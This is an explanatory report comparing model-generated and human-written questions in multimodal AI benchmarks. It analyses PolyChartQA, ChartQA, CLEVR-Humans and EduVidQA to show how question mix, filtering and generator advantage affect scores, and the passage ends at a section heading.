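# Model-generated and human-written questions as benchmarks for multimodal AI

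## How models write benchmark questions, and what a fair benchmark requires

A visual question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of images or videos with questions about them. Each question has a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers have stored as correct. For example, one item might show a bar chart of monthly rainfall in four cities and ask which city had the driest March. Researchers use such benchmarks to compare vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text.

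AI models now write many benchmark questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Language models generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of them. Benchmark creators wrote items by hand in 43.3%, and some benchmarks used both methods.

A benchmark score is useful only if it is good evidence of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, a property psychologists call construct validity. When one model writes the questions and a similar model answers them, the score may not mean the same thing as a score on human-written questions.

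### How answers become a score

The model under test, called the answerer, receives an image and a question. In a multiple-choice benchmark, it also receives several options, one correct and the rest wrong. The wrong options are called distractors. A program compares the chosen option with the reference answer, and accuracy is the share of questions on which the two match. With four options, random guessing yields 25% on average, so an accuracy of 40% is only 15 percentage points better than guessing.

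Free-form answers are harder to score because two acceptable answers, such as "40 mm" and "about four centimetres", can share hardly any characters. Many benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a response matches the reference answer. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the scoring and 17.1% used an LLM judge. Judges make mistakes, and some builders use them only as a last resort. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scored multiple-choice answers by exact match and short answers by numeric or symbolic comparison where possible, which left about 22% of responses for a judge.

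### From a source image to a finished question

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a typical process in *CaptionQA*, a benchmark that tests whether a caption carries enough information to replace the image. They began with 657 images, including photographs, tax forms, product pages and scenes from robotics. Experts, working from drafts by GPT-5, listed 69 kinds of information that a user might need, such as the colour of an object or whether a table has headers.

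For each image and each kind of information, the pipeline prompted a VLM to write multiple-choice questions with a single correct option, or to return nothing if no sensible question existed. Three OpenAI models served as generators, the models that write a benchmark's questions. A text-only model then tried each question ten times without the image, with the options reordered each time. The pipeline automatically discarded questions that this model answered correctly noticeably more often than chance. It also merged near-duplicates.

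GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the remaining questions with the image in view, and could also flag a question as ambiguous or unanswerable. If both picked the reference answer, the question entered the benchmark directly. Human annotators repaired or discarded the rest. Screening by the models cut the number of questions people had to review by more than 90%. In samples of 50 questions per domain, the share of correct questions rose from 86–88% before this stage to 95–100% after it. The finished benchmark has 33,027 questions.

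Other benchmark builders change the source material or the checks. In *MHPR* (2026), the generator writes questions from an image's caption, three VLMs answer each draft, and people review mainly the drafts on which the VLMs disagree. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires the generator to supply a plan that software tools can carry out on the image. A language model without access to the image then derives an answer from the tools' output, and the benchmark keeps the question only if this answer matches the reference answer.

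Filters of this kind remove errors, but they can also make a benchmark easier. A question on which several models agree is probably sound, but models can already answer it. In CaptionQA, GPT-5 both generated and checked questions, and it later answered close to 98% of the finished questions when it had the image. Such a high score does no harm in a test of captions, but it would leave almost no room to tell strong models apart in a test of vision.

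Some pipelines are far more selective. *DR Pixel* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini-3.5-Flash to draft questions about scientific papers, then ran the drafts through 14 automatic filters. Only 2.33% passed them all. Human reviewers then examined 1,036 of the questions that passed. They accepted 10.3% unchanged, edited 37.9% and rejected 51.7%, often because the reference answer contradicted the paper.

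### Degrees of model authorship

Questions described as "generated by a model" are produced in several ways, and some automatic questions involve no language model. A fixed template such as "What is the value of X in year Y?" can turn existing annotations into millions of questions. *Beyond Single Plots* (Efat, Song and Tavanapong, 2026) notes that many early chart datasets used templates. The paper presents PolyChartQA, which combines human-written questions with questions generated by GPT-4.1. The older ChartQA also contains both human-written and machine-generated questions.

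At the other extreme, a model writes both the question and the reference answer, as in MMBench-Live. In between, people and models share the work in various ways. A person may, for example, write the question and the correct answer and have a model write the distractors, but these can reveal the answer. In *SUREON*, a benchmark of surgical videos, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) explain that correct answers tend to differ from model-written distractors in length, detail and phrasing, and that distractors from a single model share patterns of wording that another model can learn to recognise. To address this, they showed the distractor-writing models examples of correct answers to imitate and mixed distractors from three different models.

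People may also revise a model's drafts, as they did for 393 of the 500 questions in the benchmark by Hu and colleagues. Models sometimes rewrite questions that people asked. In the comparisons that follow, a question counts as model-generated if a model drafted it, even if a person checked it afterwards, and as human-written if a person composed it without a model's draft.

### Why builders use models

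The most obvious reason to have models write questions is cost. Liu and colleagues produced 5,900 new questions in one to two hours for about $30, or roughly half a cent each. Human annotation for *SimpleVQA* (2025) cost about $5,202 for some 2,025 questions, or about $2.57 each. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger one covers paying people to check the questions and answers, but the gap is wide enough to explain the appeal of using models. Low cost also makes larger benchmarks possible. CaptionQA averages 50 questions per image, and few teams could pay people to write that many.

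Models can also replace old questions quickly. Once a benchmark is on the web, its questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. Liu and colleagues designed MMBench-Live to be renewed regularly, and their keyword searches return only images uploaded within the past year.

### Five requirements, and a sixth question

The low cost of model-generated questions doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing. To be a fair substitute for human-written questions, they must meet five requirements, and a benchmark can meet some but not others.

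The most basic requirement is item validity, which means that a question is clear, answerable from the material, and paired with a correct reference answer. Reported rates vary with what the reviewers checked. Liu and colleagues manually checked answers and found 96.06% correct. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), in which GPT-6.1-Sol built 16 benchmarks from plain-language requests, reports average human pass rates of 98.2% to 99.6%. Those reviewers judged whether items matched their evidence and the intended task. Only language models, including GPT-6.1-Sol itself, rated the validity of the answers.

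Valid questions can still be too easy. Educational testing measures a question's difficulty by the proportion of test-takers who answer it correctly, and *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) applies the same measure to AI models. Model-generated questions should be about as difficult as human-written questions on the same skill. Skills need to match because a set with many questions about colours and few about calculations will look easy whoever wrote it. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) tested validity and difficulty separately on reading-comprehension questions, and found that the model-generated versions were often valid but easier for models than the human-written originals.

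A fair benchmark also has to be free of shortcuts, which are patterns in the questions or options that let a model answer correctly without the skill being tested. The usual check is blind accuracy, which is accuracy without the image or video. The further it is above chance, the more the text alone helps. On SUREON, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.2% with the video and 31.8% without it, while random guessing would score 14.6%. The model could therefore get nearly half of its advantage over guessing from the text alone, even though the builders had already removed many questions that text-only models could solve. Some shortcuts come from general expectations about a subject. Hu and colleagues removed questions whose answers followed from assumptions such as "the proposed method wins", and this filter discarded more than three quarters of the drafts that reached it.

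Many readers use benchmarks only to find out which model is better. For them, model-generated questions mainly need to rank answerers in the same order as human-written ones do. This depends on each question's discrimination, which is how well it separates stronger from weaker answerers. Zheng and colleagues calculate discrimination as the correlation between success on one question and the score on the remaining questions. A question that every answerer gets right, or that every one gets wrong, has no discrimination and doesn't affect the ranking.

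An invented example shows how difficulty and ordering come apart. Three VLMs take a human-written chart test and two model-generated replacements:

| Answerer | Human-written | Replacement 1 | Replacement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| Model C | 40% | 60% | 48% |

Replacement 1 raises every score by 20 points but preserves the order of the models and the gaps between them, so a company choosing between A and B would make the same choice. But anyone who reads 80% as evidence that Model A has nearly mastered charts would be wrong. Replacement 2 appears as difficult as the human-written test because both have an average score of 50%, but it reverses the order of B and C.

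Suppose now that Model C wrote Replacement 2. Its rise might then reflect a generator advantage, the extra score that a model gets on its own questions beyond what its general ability predicts. A fair benchmark should give its generator no such benefit. A model that scores ten points higher on its own questions than on those of other generators may simply write easy questions, in which case its competitors will also gain ten points on them. Only a gain beyond theirs counts as an advantage. A related risk arises when a model checks questions written by a model from the same developer, so *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) always uses a checking model from a different family than the generator.

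Questions could meet all five requirements and still be unlike anything that people ask. *From Images to Tasks* (2026) compares the abilities that 253 benchmark papers test with those that users call on in real sessions. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) looks at wording. Its authors collected 653 questions about images from Korean online communities, many as vague as "How do I remove this?", had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one explicitly, and had people check the results. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% on the original questions to 57.6% on the rewritten ones, while the score of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%, narrowing the gap between them from about 27 points to 15.

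Vague wording is probably only part of the explanation. The rewrites also put details from the image into the text, so the model had less to find in the image. In addition, the builders had discarded questions that three earlier models answered well in the original wording, which may have favoured questions that clearer wording would help. Even so, the explicit style common in benchmarks can make small models look closer to large ones than they are on the questions users type.

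## Human-written and GPT-4.1-written questions about multi-chart figures

The most direct way to compare human-written and model-written questions is to have a person and a model write about the same images under the same rules, then give both sets to the same answerers. Efat and colleagues came close to this with PolyChartQA, a benchmark of figures that each contain several charts. (*POLYCHARTQA*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, presents an unrelated multilingual benchmark with the same name.) The three strongest answerers scored 9 to 27 percentage points higher on questions GPT-4.1 wrote than on those a person wrote. But the two sets also cover different figures, ask for different things and went through different checks, so authorship may not account for the whole gap.

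### How the two sets came about

The figures come from 168 papers published in 2024 at four computer science conferences. Efat and colleagues kept 534 figures that combine two or more charts, for a total of 2,297 charts. The median figure has three charts and the largest has 72. In about 86% of the figures, all the charts are the same type.

Both sets follow guidelines the researchers fixed before anyone wrote a question. Answers are free-form, and each question must be answerable from the figure alone. A question may not give a chart's position, as in "the left chart", so the answerer has to work out which chart to read. Finding the right chart is a large part of the task. In a separate experiment, the researchers took 365 questions from MultiChartQA, an earlier human-written benchmark, and asked each one twice, once with only the relevant chart and once with all the related charts merged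 into a single image. The three commercial models scored 27 to 37 points lower with the merged image.

The guidelines define three levels of difficulty. An easy question is about a single chart. A medium question requires comparing or combining information from several charts, and a hard one takes several steps across charts, such as finding a label in one legend and using it to read another chart. The questions also fall into three types. Structural questions ask about visual features such as colours and labels, data-retrieval questions ask for a value or a count, and reasoning questions ask for a comparison, a trend or some other inference.

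The first author, a graduate student in computer science, wrote 520 questions about 238 figures. The two co-authors split these between them and checked whether each question was clear and had a correct answer. The team then dropped one question and revised 98, which left 519 questions about 237 figures.

For the other set, GPT-4.1 received each figure along with the definitions and wrote the questions and reference answers. It produced 4,308 question-answer pairs, about eight per figure. The same graduate student checked every pair and discarded 2,133, or 49.5%, leaving 2,175 questions about 531 figures. Some discarded pairs had a wrong answer, more than one valid answer, or invented content. Others broke benchmark rules, for example by naming a chart's position or relying on the caption. The 49.5% therefore isn't an error rate, and Efat and colleagues don't report how many pairs failed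 for each reason.

One question from each set, both labelled as easy data retrieval, shows the difference in style. The student's question asks for the KS@3 score of one strategy on one dataset when 10% of the edges are aligned, and the reference answer is 0.7. GPT-4.1's question is "What is the average accuracy value for token pruning with EViT?", and the reference answer is 43.6. A model only has to find one method to answer GPT-4.1's question, while the student's question requires finding the right dataset, strategy and percentage of aligned edges.

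Two examples can't establish a pattern, and GPT-4.1 also wrote questions that span several charts. Short questions can be difficult too. None of the nine answerers correctly answered the human-written question "Which tag has the lowest frequency on The Pile dataset?" The correct answer was "energy and mining".

### Accuracy on each set

Three commercial VLMs (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), four smaller open models, and two models built for charts (MatCha and ChartGemma) answered the questions. An LLM judge scored their answers.

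The researchers chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge based on a test with 100 randomly drawn questions. A person and three candidate models marked seven answerers' responses to these questions. Claude agreed with the person on 93% to 98% of answers, depending on the answerer, compared with 89% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and 81% to 93% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude's Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.73 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

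The following accuracies are for zero-shot prompting, in which the model receives the figure and the question without worked examples or a request to reason step by step. Differences are in percentage points and are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Answerer | Human-written | GPT-4.1-written | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 80.3% | +12.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.7% | 74.9% | +9.2 |
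| GPT-4.1 | 59.0% | 86.0% | +27.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 50.7% | 63.8% | +13.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.6% | 27.5% | +6.9 |
| ChartGemma | 18.1% | 28.3% | +10.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.2% | 17.9% | +0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.6% | 11.7% | +0.1 |
| MatCha | 8.3% | 5.4% | −2.9 |

The 27.4% gap in the paper's abstract is the largest in the study. It comes from GPT-4.1 answering its own questions with a step-by-step prompt. GPT-4.1 gained about twice as much as any other model, as one would expect if it had an advantage on questions it generated. The gaps for the other capable models, Claude, Gemini and Pixtral, are 9 to 13 points and better indicate how much easier the generated questions are in general.

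These gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 519 human-written questions, the margin of error on each commercial model's gap is about 4.5 points, or somewhat more if a model that misses one question about a figure is more likely to miss the others. Efat and colleagues ran a chi-squared test on the raw differences and found most of them statistically significant.

Among the weak models, LLaVA and Llama each did about as badly on the human-written questions as on the generated ones, probably because they read charts too poorly for the choice of question to matter much. But ChartGemma, which also scored low, answered 18% of the human-written questions correctly and 28% of the generated ones.

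MatCha did better on the human-written questions, and at these sample sizes chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 70 times. Efat and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1's set has a much larger share of structural questions. On the human-written set, every model except MatCha did best on structural questions, so the larger share may have helped the other models more than it helped MatCha.

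More careful prompting hardly changed the gap for the commercial models. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude had a gap of 8.2 points, Gemini 11.7 and GPT-4.1 27.4. The researchers also tried a three-stage prompt on the human-written questions, asking the model to describe each chart, work through the problem and then check its answer. This raised Claude's score to 71.1%, still below the 74.9% it got on GPT-4.1's questions with the plain prompt.

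The choice of judge doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-4.1 and Gemini judged both sets more leniently than Claude did, so most scores rose together. Across all three judges, the gap was 9.2 to 9.7 points for Claude, 11.7 to 13.0 for Gemini, and 23.4 to 27.0 for GPT-4.1.

People also scored every answer to the human-written questions, and their scores were within about 2.5 points of the judge's for every model. They didn't score the whole generated set, so the judge could still have widened the gap by accepting too many wrong answers only there. The check on 100 questions makes a large effect unlikely, because four fifths of PolyChartQA is generated and most of the sampled questions probably were too.

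### Other differences between the sets

A fair comparison of authors would hold everything else constant. PolyChartQA doesn't, as its published counts make clear:

| | Human-written | GPT-4.1-written |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 519 | 2,175 |
| Figures covered | 237 | 531 |
| Charts per figure (mean) | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Structural questions | 17% | 35% |
| Data-retrieval questions | 27% | 14% |
| Reasoning questions | 56% | 51% |
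| Easy | 56% | 56% |
| Medium | 32% | 40% |
| Hard | 11% | 5% |
| Question length (mean, in tokens) | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| Word-pair diversity (Distinct-2) | 0.45 | 0.34 |

The counts imply that 234 figures have both kinds of question, while nearly 300 have only generated ones. A comparison limited to the shared figures would show whether the choice of figures matters, but Efat and colleagues don't report one. The number of charts per figure probably isn't the explanation. GPT-4.1's set has more, which should make it slightly harder, since models generally do worse as the number grows.

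The student may still have picked figures that are hard in other ways, or asked about their hardest parts. Efat and colleagues examined a third of the human-written questions that every model got wrong. The most common errors were following the wrong line in a line plot (21–26%), misreading a value (15–26%) and reading the wrong chart (15–21%). The researchers didn't do a matching analysis of the generated questions, which would have shown whether GPT-4.1 asks less often about crowded line plots.

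One student wrote all the human questions, and another person following the same guidelines might have written easier or harder ones. The study therefore compares GPT-4.1 with this particular author and doesn't show how much the gap would vary between human authors.

The two sets also differ in wording. Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs, so repeated phrasing lowers it. The student's questions score higher, but the comparison is uneven because GPT-4.1's set contains about five times as much text, and common word pairs recur more often in a larger collection. People can also write repetitively. The 2,000 human-written questions in MultiChartQA score only 0.23.

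GPT-4.1's questions are on average about three tokens longer than the human-written ones (a token is a word or part of a word). The extra words may help a model find the right chart by naming more of its labels. Finding the chart is a large part of the task in this benchmark, but nobody has tested whether the extra words help on these questions.

### How much the mix of questions explains

GPT-4.1's set has twice the student's share of structural questions and half the share of data-retrieval questions. This mix makes the generated set easier for the commercial models, which do best on structural questions and worst on data-retrieval questions. On the human-written questions, their accuracy was between 20.5 and 35.1 points lower on data-retrieval questions than on structural ones, with reasoning questions in between.

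To estimate the effect, suppose that a model's accuracy on each type of human-written question stays the same and only the proportions change to those of GPT-4.1's set. If S, R and D are its accuracies on structural, reasoning and data-retrieval questions, its overall score changes by:

0.179 × S − 0.047 × R − 0.133 × D

Each coefficient is the difference between a type's shares in the two sets. For structural questions, for example, the share rises from 17.1% to 35.1%, or by 17.9 points before rounding. The three changes cancel out, so the formula can also take this form:

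0.133 × (S − D) + 0.047 × (S − R)

The first term is 2.7 points if accuracy drops by 20.5 points from structural to data-retrieval questions, and 4.7 if it drops by 35.1. The second term adds between zero and 1.6 points, depending on where reasoning questions fall. In total, the mix of question types explains roughly 3 to 6 points of the gap.

The question mix explains between 30% and 70% of Claude's 9.2-point gap. The remaining 3 to 6.5 points are comparable to the margin of error, so Claude might show little or no gap on two sets with the same mix. For Gemini, the mix explains between about a fifth and a half of the gap. For GPT-4.1, it explains less than a quarter, and at least 20 points remain. These ranges are wide because the text of Efat and colleagues' paper gives only the smallest and largest drops among the commercial models, not each model's drop.

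The estimate is smaller when it uses accuracies on GPT-4.1's questions instead. For the commercial models and Pixtral, those accuracies were only 10.7 to 22.9 points lower on data-retrieval questions than on structural ones, so the mix of question types explains about 1.4 to 4.1 points.

The smaller drop implies that having GPT-4.1 write the questions instead of the student raised the commercial models' scores more, on average, on data-retrieval questions than on structural ones. GPT-4.1 wrote fewer questions that ask for a value, and those it did write were also easier than the student's.

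Differences in the difficulty labels matter less. The share of hard questions is more than twice as large in the human-written set, but it is small in both sets. The commercial models' accuracy on human-written questions fell by 17 to 29 points from easy to hard, so matching the proportions of easy, medium and hard questions would change their scores by at most 2 points. This change can't simply be added to the effect of question type, because the two overlap.

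The labels are also coarse. They record how many charts and steps a question involves, but a question about one chart can still require a model to tell apart two lines that nearly overlap. Questions with the same type and difficulty labels can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to answer.

### A filter that keeps what GPT-4.1 can read

Efat and colleagues ran no experiment to find out why the generated questions were easier. The way they filtered the drafts suggests one explanation.

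GPT-4.1 wrote each reference answer from its own reading of the figure. When it misread a value, the student deleted the question instead of correcting the answer. Most of the remaining questions are therefore ones that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly at least once. If it couldn't make out a line hidden behind several others, a question about that line had little chance of reaching the benchmark. Other VLMs probably have trouble with many of the same details, so deleting these questions would make the benchmark easier for them too, though less so than for GPT-4.1.

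For the human-written set, the student could ask about anything a person can read in the figure. The team revised 98 questions and dropped one after the co-authors found problems with them.

The shortage of hard questions fits this explanation. Efat and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for about equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. A third of the 4,308 drafts would be about 1,400 hard questions, but only 100 of the final 2,175 have that label. Relabelling can't explain the whole gap, because the student changed the difficulty label of only 19% of the surviving questions, or about 400. Even if all of those were originally hard, about 900 would still be missing. Either GPT-4.1 wrote far fewer hard questions than requested or the student deleted most of them, but the published counts don't show which.

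To test how much the filter matters, someone could correct the wrong reference answers by hand, put the otherwise sound questions back into the set, and run the answerers again. If the gap shrank, the filter would be at least partly responsible, but if it stayed the same, GPT-4.1 must have written easier questions even before filtering.

Another possibility is that the human-written set contains more faulty reference answers, which would lower every model's score. The co-authors' check led to changes in nearly a fifth of the student's questions, and each question had only one checker, so some mistakes may remain. GPT-4.1's questions also had only one checker for correctness, but that person could discard anything doubtful. Scores from people who hadn't seen the reference answers would help to separate hard questions from faulty ones, but PolyChartQA doesn't include any.

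### Newer models

All nine models that answered the questions date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2026. Several recent benchmarks test newer models on multi-chart figures, but they don't compare human-written questions with model-generated ones. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 2,650 questions, all composed with interactive software assistance and reviewed by people. *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (Evans, Naiman and colleagues, 2026) fills in question templates and computes the answers from the data behind artificial charts. *LongChart VQA* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a partly automatic pipeline in which experts designed the relationships between charts and checked the finished questions.

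Results from two studies suggest that the mix of questions would still affect a comparison today. All 15 models that Lu and colleagues tested were less accurate on questions where one finding determined where to look next than on questions that combined independent observations. GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, scored 64.4% on the first kind and 81.8% on the second. When Xiao and colleagues gave ten models only the charts they needed, average accuracy fell to 33.8% on questions with five computation steps and 15.3% on those with more than six.

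The gap between models' accuracy on PolyChartQA's human-written and GPT-4.1-written questions may well have changed, since models have become better at answering questions about charts. *ChartMuseum* is a set of 1,162 human-written questions about real charts. According to *Chartography* (2026), the best model scored about 63% on it at its release, and current frontier models score above 80%. A model that answered 95% of PolyChartQA's human-written questions could score at most 5 points higher on the generated ones, however easy they were. A small gap between two nearly solved sets would therefore not show that models had learned to write questions as hard as the human-written ones.

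People can still write chart questions that the newest models often get wrong. In *Chartography*, domain experts wrote questions about specialised graphics such as survival curves and contour maps. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% on these questions, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%, according to results published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work. But the charts are unusual, so it's unclear from these scores how much of the difficulty comes from having experts write the questions. To find out, a current model would have to write questions about the same charts.

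## Other visual datasets that contain both kinds of question

PolyChartQA is one of several visual datasets with questions from both people and machines. ChartQA's test set is half human-written and half machine-generated. CLEVR, which pairs rendered scenes with template-generated questions, has a human-written companion set. EduVidQA has questions about lectures, some written by GPT-4o and others by students. In all three, models mostly scored higher on the machine-generated questions. But the two kinds of question usually differ in more than who wrote them, and in ChartQA much of the gap for strong models disappears when the questions are about equally complex.

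### How ChartQA's two halves came about

*ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) uses bar, line and pie charts from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Crowdworkers wrote 9,608 questions, two for each chart. The researchers asked them for questions that combine at least two operations, such as a sum and a comparison, or that refer to visual features such as colour or height. A second worker answered each question, and the researchers settled disagreements. In a sample of 300 human-written questions, 76% required combining operations, and 13% asked only for a value.

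The other 23,111 questions, which later papers call the "augmented" half, came from T5, a text-only language model much older and weaker than GPT-4.1. The researchers trained T5 on reading-comprehension questions and then gave it summaries that people at Statista had written for the charts. One copy picked possible answers out of a summary, and another wrote a question for each answer. Neither copy had the chart as input. A program then discarded every question whose answer didn't appear in the chart's data table. The researchers checked 1,250 of the remaining questions and found that 86.6% were complete, answerable and correct. They also removed invalid questions from the test set by hand.

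The program's filter probably made the questions simpler as well as more accurate. The difference between two bars, for example, is rarely a number in the data table, so a question asking for it would usually fail. Crowdworkers had instructions to write this kind of question. T5's questions also seldom ask about the chart's appearance. *Chart Question Answering (2022)*, a survey of the field, lists the lack of questions about visual elements as a limitation of these questions.

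The charts differ too. All the augmented questions are about Statista charts, 89% of which are bar charts. The human-written questions cover all four sources, and 65% of their charts are bar charts. The two halves share only a short free-form answer format and a scoring rule that counts a number as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer.

### The gap in 2022

Masry and colleagues tested several models on 1,250 questions from each half. Most of these models extracted a data table from the chart and then answered from it, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

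| Answerer | Human-written | Augmented | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaPas | 28.7% | 53.8% | +25.1 |
| VisionTaPas | 29.6% | 61.4% | +31.8 |
| T5 | 25.1% | 57.0% | +31.8 |
| VL-T5 | 26.2% | 56.9% | +30.6 |
| VisionTaPas, trained only on PlotQA | 25.1% | 38.8% | +13.7 |
| VL-T5, trained only on PlotQA | 22.1% | 19.8% | −2.2 |

Training explains part of the gap. The first four models were trained on ChartQA's training questions, which include almost three augmented questions for every human-written one. The last two were trained only on PlotQA, an older dataset of template questions. The gap shrank by more than half for VisionTaPas and reversed for VL-T5, although VL-T5's difference of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. Both models also scored lower overall, which left less room for a gap.

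### Comparing questions of similar complexity

*Unraveling the Truth* (Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues, 2024), the most recent study to report detailed results for each half of ChartQA's test set, sorts the charts and questions by complexity. A chart is simple if its data table has two columns and complex if it has more. A question is simple if a person could answer it in one step. By these definitions, 75% of the human-written questions are complex, compared with 17% of the augmented ones.

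In the table below, each cell gives the accuracy on human-written questions first and on augmented questions second.

| Chart and question | Number of questions | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | MatCha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chart, simple question | 149 / 876 | 88.6% / 94.2% | 87.9% / 91.3% | 57.0% / 91.4% |
| Simple chart, complex question | 450 / 165 | 88.2% / 88.5% | 81.1% / 80.6% | 30.2% / 65.4% |
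| Complex chart, simple question | 143 / 133 | 81.8% / 80.5% | 80.4% / 81.2% | 45.4% / 78.1% |
| Complex chart, complex question | 419 / 38 | 83.3% / 71.1% | 74.5% / 65.8% | 25.3% / 34.2% |

Taking all the questions together, GPT-4o scored 85.7% on the human-written half and 91.2% on the augmented half, a gap of 5.5 points. Gemini's gap was 8.5 points. To see how much of this comes from complexity, suppose that the human-written half had the same proportions of simple and complex items as the augmented half. GPT-4o's score on it would then be:

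0.723 × 88.6 + 0.136 × 88.2 + 0.110 × 81.8 + 0.031 × 83.3 ≈ 87.6%

The gap would fall to 3.5 points for GPT-4o and, by the same calculation, to 2.2 for Gemini. If the augmented half instead had the proportions of the human-written half, the gap would reverse, and GPT-4o would score 3.8 points lower on the augmented questions and Gemini 2.8 points lower. This reversal depends heavily on 38 augmented questions in the most complex group, of which GPT-4o missed 11, so it is weak evidence that T5's questions were harder. With either adjustment, little of the original gap remains for these two models.

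A wider range of models shows a similar pattern on simple questions about complex charts. The five models in the study that weren't built specifically for charts scored between 10.7 points lower and 1.5 points higher on the augmented questions in this group than on the human-written ones.

MatCha, by contrast, had an overall gap of about 51 points, and adjusting for complexity still leaves a gap of 25 to 34. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that chart-specific models such as MatCha did well on augmented questions because they had seen similar ones in training. Such exposure can badly distort comparisons between models. MatCha came within 3 points of GPT-4o on simple augmented questions about simple charts, which make up 72% of the augmented half, but was 58 points behind on complex human-written questions about complex charts.

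### How close both halves are to the ceiling

Reports on newer models usually give a single ChartQA score. Because the two halves of the test set are equal in size, that score still limits how large the gap between a model's scores on them can be. A model with an overall accuracy of *a* percent must score at least 2*a* − 100 on the human-written half, even if it answers every augmented question correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 90.5% overall, so it must have answered at least 81% of the human-written questions correctly, and its score on the augmented half was at most 19 points higher.

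Newer models are even closer to the ceiling, and neither half of ChartQA now distinguishes the best models from one another. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 150 questions from ChartQA's validation set. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered 92.7% correctly, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 94.7%. If about half of the sampled questions were human-written, Gemini must have answered at least about 89% of those correctly. *Chartography* attributes many of the remaining errors on older chart benchmarks to faulty reference answers.

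### Template questions in CLEVR

CLEVR, released in 2017, contains rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A program fills in templates to make questions such as "How many metal cubes are behind the red sphere?" and computes the answers from the data that describes each scene. CLEVR can therefore be used to compare template questions with human-written ones, but not to measure how well a modern model writes questions.

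*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced CLEVR-Humans, a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about CLEVR scenes. A model trained only on template questions scored 95.4% on CLEVR but 54.0% on CLEVR-Humans. Further training on human-written questions raised its CLEVR-Humans score to 66.6%. MAC, a later model by Hudson and Manning (2018), scored 98.9% on CLEVR and 57.4% on CLEVR-Humans, and its CLEVR-Humans score rose to 81.5% after the extra training.

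Both sets use the same kind of image and short answers, but the wording differs, and some of the human-written questions require skills that the templates don't cover. The crowdworkers also had instructions to write questions that a smart robot would find hard. MAC's extra training closed 24 of the 41.5 points between its two scores, so much of the gap came from unfamiliar questions rather than an inability to recognize the objects. Current VLMs were trained on far more varied language than these models, so unfamiliar wording would probably lower their scores less.

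### Questions from GPT-4o and from students

*EduVidQA* (Ray, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is closer to PolyChartQA because a modern VLM wrote one of its sets. The human-written set has 270 questions that viewers asked in YouTube comments on computer science lectures. Experts wrote or corrected the answers without using language models. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic set's questions and answers from lecture transcripts illustrated with frames from the videos. The synthetic test set has 1,074 questions.

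The answerers received part of the transcript and one or more frames from around the relevant moment, and had to write a full explanation. Ray and colleagues scored the facts in each explanation against the reference answer for precision (how far those facts agree with the reference) and recall (how much of the reference the explanation covers).

Gemini 1.5's precision was 73.3% on GPT-4o's questions and 63.3% on the students'. Its recall dropped much further, from 51.0% to 25.2%. The four open models had trained on other questions from the synthetic set, which is another reason they would do better on it. Their recall was between 43% and 65% on GPT-4o's questions and between 22% and 29% on the students'. Ray and colleagues give no score for GPT-4o on its own questions, so the results don't show whether it had a generator advantage.

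Both sets of questions are about computer science lectures and require long answers, but they have little else in common. The lectures come from different courses, and the videos with student questions are about three times as long. Most of GPT-4o's questions are medium difficulty, while the students' questions are spread more evenly across easy, medium and hard.

The reference answers may matter even more. GPT-4o's average 123 words and the experts' average 45. Recall was lower on the students' questions, even though shorter answers should be easier to cover completely. One possible reason is that experts often made a specific point that the models missed. Another is that Gemini tends to choose the same facts as GPT-4o when explaining a topic, and so matches its reference answers more often. In that case, the higher score would partly reflect similar answers rather than easier questions.

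The results also depend on the metric. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, Gemini scored slightly higher on the students' questions (30.8) than on GPT-4o's (28.6).

Filtering should have made GPT-4o's questions harder, so it doesn't explain why they produced higher scores. Ray and colleagues had removed about a quarter of the synthetic questions because GPT-4o could answer them without the lecture, and they didn't apply this filter to the students' questions. Synthetic questions can also look realistic and still produce very different scores from students' questions. Two graduate students examined 500 of GPT-4o's questions, and one judged 98% of them to be natural for a student to ask, while the other judged 97% to be.

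### ChartMuseum and the case for writing by hand

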